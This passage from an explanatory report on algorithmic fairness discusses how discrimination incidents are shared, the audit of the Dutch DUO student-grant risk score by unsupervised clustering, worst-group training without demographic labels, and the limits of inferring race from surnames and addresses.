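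Meuwese and colleagues say other municipalities already use the Rotterdam opinion in this way, but they describe their evidence as anecdotal. All three hold positions at Algorithm Audit. They think the reasoning would also apply to a similar system that Amsterdam piloted and decided in early 2024 not to adopt, but they don't credit the opinion with that decision.

In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Algorithm Audit*, Algorithm Audit's staff tell the Fund, one of the foundation's funders, about opinions on several other risk profiling methods and on a classifier that detects disinformation on Twitter. One piece of advice was not to use a person's SIM card type, because it can stand in for ethnicity. Few teams would have thought of that themselves. Anyone can submit a case, but the process is slow. For one model, the Rotterdam committee met on 30 June 2023, approved its text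 two months later and published it in November. Meuwese and colleagues leave open who may issue such opinions. They consider letting anyone do so, which would bring back the problem of reliability.

Rotterdam's model also has an entry, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the national register of government algorithms. The entry explains what the model was for and when it was used, but its "Impact assessment" section contains only "Field not filled in". An official in another city who found this entry would learn that the model existed, but could easily miss the dispute over its variables.

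The UK has its own register, based on a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. *Designing transparency for government AI* (2026) explains that public bodies use it to publish how and why they use algorithmic tools. It became mandatory for central government departments and their associated public bodies in 2025, and they had published 125 records by April 2026. According to the Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, each record has a plain summary for the public and a more detailed part for experts. Organisations can use the register to find out who else uses a certain kind of tool and ask them about it. But the register is mainly meant to let citizens hold government to account, and a department can describe a tool accurately without ever having tested it for discrimination.

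### The risk of admitting a problem

The lender in the example wrote that it had approved disabled applicants at 71% of the rate for everyone else. A lawyer for a rejected applicant could use that record against the lender. McGregor thinks this sort of risk is why companies have not contributed more. After eight years, companies and governments are not each collecting incidents and sharing them as he had hoped. A company that documents a harm may have to hand over the document in a lawsuit, so the companies that best understand a failure have the most reason not to write it down.

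McGregor thinks the problem may get worse. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. He is writing about liability for harmful products rather than discrimination law, but a lender's lawyers would probably give similar advice. Companies also worry about their reputation, as Holstein and colleagues found when they looked for people to interview.

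A gatekeeper could remove the contributor's name, but this protects a large bank better than a small lender with an unusual product, because the details that make an entry useful can also identify its author. A court could also still demand the lender's own copy. McGregor points to aviation, where people report failures because they know the aim is to prevent the next one rather than to punish. He says AI does not yet have such a culture.

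McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. In the lender's case, the requirement might be "do not use completion time". The lender could probably share that sentence safely, but it leaves out the mechanism and the test, so a second lender could not tell whether it applied to its own customers. The process is not yet proven, and McGregor is working on its design with another organisation, Arcadia Impact. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, which they have long experience of sharing, and perhaps extend the system later, so discrimination would be covered only at that later stage, if at all.

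Compulsory reporting is different because filing a record is not a voluntary admission of fault. By the end of 2025, UK departments had published records for all the tools they had identified that March as covered. This shows that a government can get its own departments to describe their tools, but not that they will describe what went wrong. The Rotterdam opinion dealt with what went wrong, but the city had not commissioned it. Journalists had obtained the technical documents through freedom of information requests, which a private lender would not normally have to answer. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require some companies to report incidents to the authorities, but McGregor notes that they cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases.

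Nobody appears to have shown that any of these designs gets companies to share fairness problems with one another. Many companies may not have much to share. FAID, a tool from the Alan Turing Institute, gives teams templates for recording fairness risks and design decisions. Its *Fairness Reporting* says that many development teams find it hard to keep a record of what their experiments found. FAID is meant for the people involved in developing one system, not for outsiders. The Turing team told DSIT that it had seen "early uptake" of its approaches, but gave no figures. A lender that used FAID would have most of the material for an entry, but it would also have one more document that a court could ask to see.

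## Searching for unequal treatment without group labels

A lender that finds no shared record about a model like its own has to look for problems itself. Veale and Binns suggested doing this with unsupervised learning and "pedagogically interpretable algorithms", and collecting sensitive data only to test the most worrying signs of unequal treatment.

A pedagogical method trains a simple model to imitate a complex one, so that people can read the simple model's rules. Suppose the lender runs 10,000 applications through its model, then trains a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the model's decisions rather than repayment. The tree reproduces 93% of the decisions, and one of its rules is to refuse tenants who have moved more than three times in five years. The lender can then ask who moves that often. Recent refugees might, and so might people who have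 left a violent partner, and the lender can test either hypothesis.

The tree gets the other 700 decisions wrong, which could include those for most applicants from a small minority. Even a perfect imitation would not show whom a rule affects. A Dutch government agency used a rule simple enough to print on a page, but the discrimination it caused went unnoticed for over ten years.

### The Dutch student grants case

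The Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) paid grants to students who lived away from their parents. Some students claimed the grant without living at the address they gave, so DUO carried out checks. Between 2012 and 2023 it used a risk score to steer them. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, give the formula:

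$$\text{risk score} = R_1 \times (R_2 + R_3)$$

R₁ depends on the type of education and ranges from 0.8 for university to 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training. R₂ comes from a table of age and distance to the parents' address, with more points for students who are younger or live closer. R₃ adds as many as 30 points for certain discrepancies between official records of the student's age, and takes into account how long the student has lived away from home.

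A 21-year-old who lives 3 km from her parents and has no discrepancies gets 65 points from the table, which become 78 if she is in the lowest levels of vocational training and 52 if she is at university. DUO treated scores of 60 and above as high risk, so only the vocational student counts as high risk. If she lived 30 km away, her score would be 24.

The formula doesn't refer to origin, but it disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background (those born outside Europe or with at least one parent born there). DUO used the formula to score more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the education minister apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination and announced EUR 61 million in compensation.

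Algorithm Audit, the foundation behind the Rotterdam opinion, had already measured the disparity using data from Statistics Netherlands. Holstege and colleagues, most of whom work at the foundation, then tried to find it again without those data. They already knew the answer, so this only tested the method.

### How the clustering works

The auditor first chooses a bias metric, a number for each person that should not differ systematically between groups. Holstege and colleagues chose whether a student's score counted as high risk, which amounts to checking demographic parity. They could not measure whether the suspicion was correct, because DUO had established this for only 3,179 students.

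The algorithm starts with all the students in one cluster. It repeatedly takes the cluster in which the metric varies most and splits it in two. If p is the share of high-risk students in a cluster, the variation (the standard deviation) is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is zero if all the students have the same rating and greatest if half of them are high risk. A cluster with 50% high-risk students scores 0.5 and one with 3% scores 0.17, so the algorithm would split the first. It splits a cluster by grouping students with similar education, age and distance, without using their ratings. It keeps the two new clusters only if both exceed a minimum size, and stops when no cluster can be split.

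Joanna Misztal-Radecka and Bipin Indurkhya developed this procedure in 2021 to find groups that recommendation systems serve badly. They did not specify how to test whether the differences between clusters are real, so Holstege and colleagues added a safeguard. They built the clusters on 80% of the students, then assigned the other 20% to the nearest cluster and ran the tests only on them. In simulations with no bias, the clusters differed substantially on the data used to build them, but not on new data.

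They also corrected for the number of tests. Three tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm have up to a 15% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by three, which keeps the combined chance at 5% or less but makes the tests miss more real differences.

### What the audit found

For 2014, Holstege and colleagues left out students without a usable score, mostly because the distance to their parents was unknown. The remaining 214,599 fell into three clusters:

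| Cluster | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European migration background | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | More often in vocational education, close to parents, aged 15–18 or 25–50 |
| Middle | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | More often in higher professional education |
| Lowest risk | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | All at university, often aged 19–20, far from parents |

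The auditors did not receive any individual student's origin, so they calculated the percentages for migration background from totals supplied by Statistics Netherlands. The four types of education, five age bands and eight distance bands make 160 combinations, each of which belongs to a single cluster. For each combination, Statistics Netherlands provided the share of students with a non-European background, and the auditors averaged these shares within each cluster, weighted by number of students. For example, a cluster with 300 students from a combination with 50% and 100 from one with 10% would contain 150 + 10 = 160 such students out of 400, or 40%.

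The table's figures imply that about 35% of the students with a non-European background were in the highest-risk cluster, compared with 12% of the others. The pattern was similar in the 2019 data, which had only two clusters. In one, 46% of students were at high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 17% and 14%.

Looking at one characteristic at a time could have misled the auditors. The score gave younger students more points, but a non-European background was more common among students aged 23 and over, so age alone would have suggested the opposite bias. However, students with a non-European background were strongly overrepresented among those aged 15 to 18 who lived within a kilometre of their parents, the kind of combination that clustering can pick out.

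### Why a cluster is only a suspicion

The audit is weaker evidence for the method than it appears from the table. The clusters came from the same three characteristics that DUO used to calculate the score, so they were almost bound to have different shares of high-risk students. In Holstege and colleagues' own simulations, an ordinary test often found significant differences in a model's predictions even when the true outcome was equally common in every cluster. They recommend a test that shuffles the true outcomes to see what differences arise by chance, but DUO had too few outcomes for that, and the audit used an ordinary test. With 42,920 students held back for testing, it found even the middle cluster significantly different from the rest, with 18.9% high-risk against 20.8%.

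The clusters therefore showed that DUO treated different kinds of students differently, which was already clear from its formula. Only the figures from Statistics Netherlands linked this to migration background. Without them, DUO would have learned that vocational students who live near their parents are often rated high risk, and could have replied that the score was meant to do this. Fewer than half of the students in the highest-risk cluster had a non-European background, so a quick look at a few of their files might not have revealed the problem either.

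The method can also miss groups. The smallest minimum cluster size that the auditors tried for 2014 was 5,000 students, so a few hundred badly treated students would go unnoticed in a larger cluster. If disabled students had been at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to education, age or distance, they would have been spread across the clusters.

Holstege and colleagues accept that the tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination. Under EU law, a rule can be justified if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and a clustering algorithm cannot determine whether it does. They present the tool as a starting point for human experts, which is close to what Veale and Binns proposed. It is free and has a version for people who cannot program. In the Dutch case, the selective test meant asking a statistics office that already had the data, but a private lender may have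 nobody to ask for such data.

### Training for the worst-off group

Other researchers try to train a fairer model without group labels instead of searching for unequal treatment. Many of them base their aim on the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. Suppose a lender's model makes errors on 5% of 900 applicants and 30% of another 100, which is 75 errors in all. A change to the model would make these rates 4% and 35%, or 71 errors. Ordinary training would favor the change because it reduces total errors, but worst-group training would not, because the change raises the error rate for the group that is already worse off.

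Without labels, the lender doesn't know who the 100 are. The usual solution is to give more weight to the cases that the model gets wrong, in the hope that many of them come from the neglected group. Adversarially reweighted learning does this with two models:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,L_i(\theta)$$

Lᵢ is the main model's error on person i, θ stands for that model's parameters and λᵢ is the weight on person i. A second model, the adversary, sets the weights to make the total weighted error as large as possible, and the main model then adjusts θ to make it as small as possible. They take turns until neither improves. The adversary calculates the weights from people's data, so it can raise the weights for a whole type of applicant on whom the main model does badly. But some cases are hard only because somebody recorded them wrongly, and Wang and colleagues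 warn that these methods can focus on such outliers.

*Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (2024) compared several of these methods. On COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, it measured how well a model ranked people by risk, on a scale where guessing scores 50. With ordinary training, the model scored 64 overall and 41 for the worst-off group. Adversarial reweighting raised the worst-off group's score to 44 and cut a measure of the differences in error rates between groups from 42 to 32, but the overall score fell to 56. Predictions for the worst-off group were still worse than guessing, and the model lost more than half of its overall advantage over guessing.

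The experiment also needed group labels, because training stopped when the worst-off group's results on a separate set of people had not improved for 20 rounds. A lender without labels could not calculate those results. When the experimenters made 10% of the outcomes wrong, some of the methods did worse than ordinary training.

A lender's records may also contain prejudiced decisions. If the model refuses a creditworthy minority applicant whom loan officers also refused, the refusal counts as correct and gets no extra weight. Ni, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, found a related pattern in COMPAS, whose recorded outcomes they regard as biased. Their model's error rates for two racial groups differed by at most 13 percentage points where it was less than 60% confident, but by 35 to 37 points where it was more than 80% confident. They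 used the uncertain cases to guide a second model and reported better fairness and accuracy than earlier methods, but they could check the fairness only because COMPAS records race.

Wang and colleagues found that improving results for the worst-off group does not necessarily narrow the gaps between groups, although some studies report that it does. They also point out that a method that looks for regions with many errors cannot guarantee fairness for any specific demographic group. For example, the worst-off applicants might be people with irregular incomes, and a model's results could improve for them while remaining just as bad for an ethnic minority.

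### Inferring the missing attribute

A lender that wants to check for discrimination against a specific group can try to infer who belongs to it. US regulators have done this because American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but, except for mortgages, generally also forbids them to record it. Between 2013 and 2016 they used inferred race in several cases against car lenders, beginning with Ally Bank, and critics questioned whether guesses could support such serious penalties. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are now considering similar methods.

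The standard method combines a surname with an address. Suppose there are m racial groups. If aₖ is the share of people with the surname who belong to group k, and bₖ is the share of group k that lives in the area, the probability that a person belongs to group k is

$$\frac{a_k b_k}{a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots + a_m b_m}$$

Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to a minority and 70% to the majority. Her area is home to 2% of the country's minority and 0.5% of its majority. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.3 × 2% = 0.6% for the minority and 0.7 × 0.5% = 0.35% for the majority, so the probability that she belongs to the minority is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.35), or 63%. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group, which is often false because relatives with the same surname live near one another.

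LinkedIn's fairness tests average over such probabilities. Its engineers had first tried to statistically correct the answers to its voluntary survey, but according to Osoba and colleagues, this gave the right direction of bias without a reliable estimate of its size.

Many audits instead assign each person to their most likely group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the electoral roll includes self-reported race. They gave each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code, then inferred race from first name, surname and address. Only 73.9% of the people the method labelled Black had described themselves as Black, and it labelled nearly a third of Black voters as white.

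By self-reported race, the average premium was $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. By inferred race, the gap was $3.42, or 29% too large. Random mislabelling alone would have made the gap smaller. When Xin and colleagues isolated that effect by replacing each premium with the average for the voter's real group, the gap shrank to $1.71. But the errors were not random, because the method tends to give people the race that is most common in their area. Insurers also price by area, so the inferred labels partly sorted people by the price of insurance in their neighbourhood.

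For Asian voters the error went the other way, reducing the gap with white voters from $2.04 to $1.77. An auditor with only inferred race would not know whether the error made a gap look larger or smaller than it was. Xin and colleagues conclude that such tests are useful for diagnosis but not as a definitive measure of discrimination. They used average premiums rather than what these voters paid. They also did not test LinkedIn's approach of averaging over probabilities, although earlier research they cite found that this can also err in either direction.

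A substitute is sometimes better than the official category. Wang and colleagues mention the *Gender Shades* study of facial analysis, which classified people by skin type because racial categories change over time and between places, and skin tone varies widely within them. A substitute works in this way when it is closer to the cause of the problem. A camera may work poorly on dark skin whatever race the person reports, but a lender has no equally obvious substitute for ethnicity.

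Researchers have also used inferred groups to train models, not just to test them. One technique treats clusters as if they were demographic groups and adds extra cases from the smaller ones. In the *Graph of Gradients* experiment with hospital records, such a method did slightly worse than ordinary training, both for the worst-off group and on the differences between groups. Wang and colleagues note that clusters and other inferred groups may not match real demographic groups, so training on them cannot guarantee fairness for a given demographic group.

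Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Fair*, say that enforcing fairness between wrongly predicted groups can make a model less fair. They work with network data, such as links between users of a social network, and use gradients instead of predicting groups. The gradients show how the model would have to change to reduce its error on each case. On one real dataset, the gradients of misclassified people from the two groups barely overlapped, so they carried a lot of information about group membership, but on another they overlapped completely. A lender without group labels could not tell which dataset its own data resembled.
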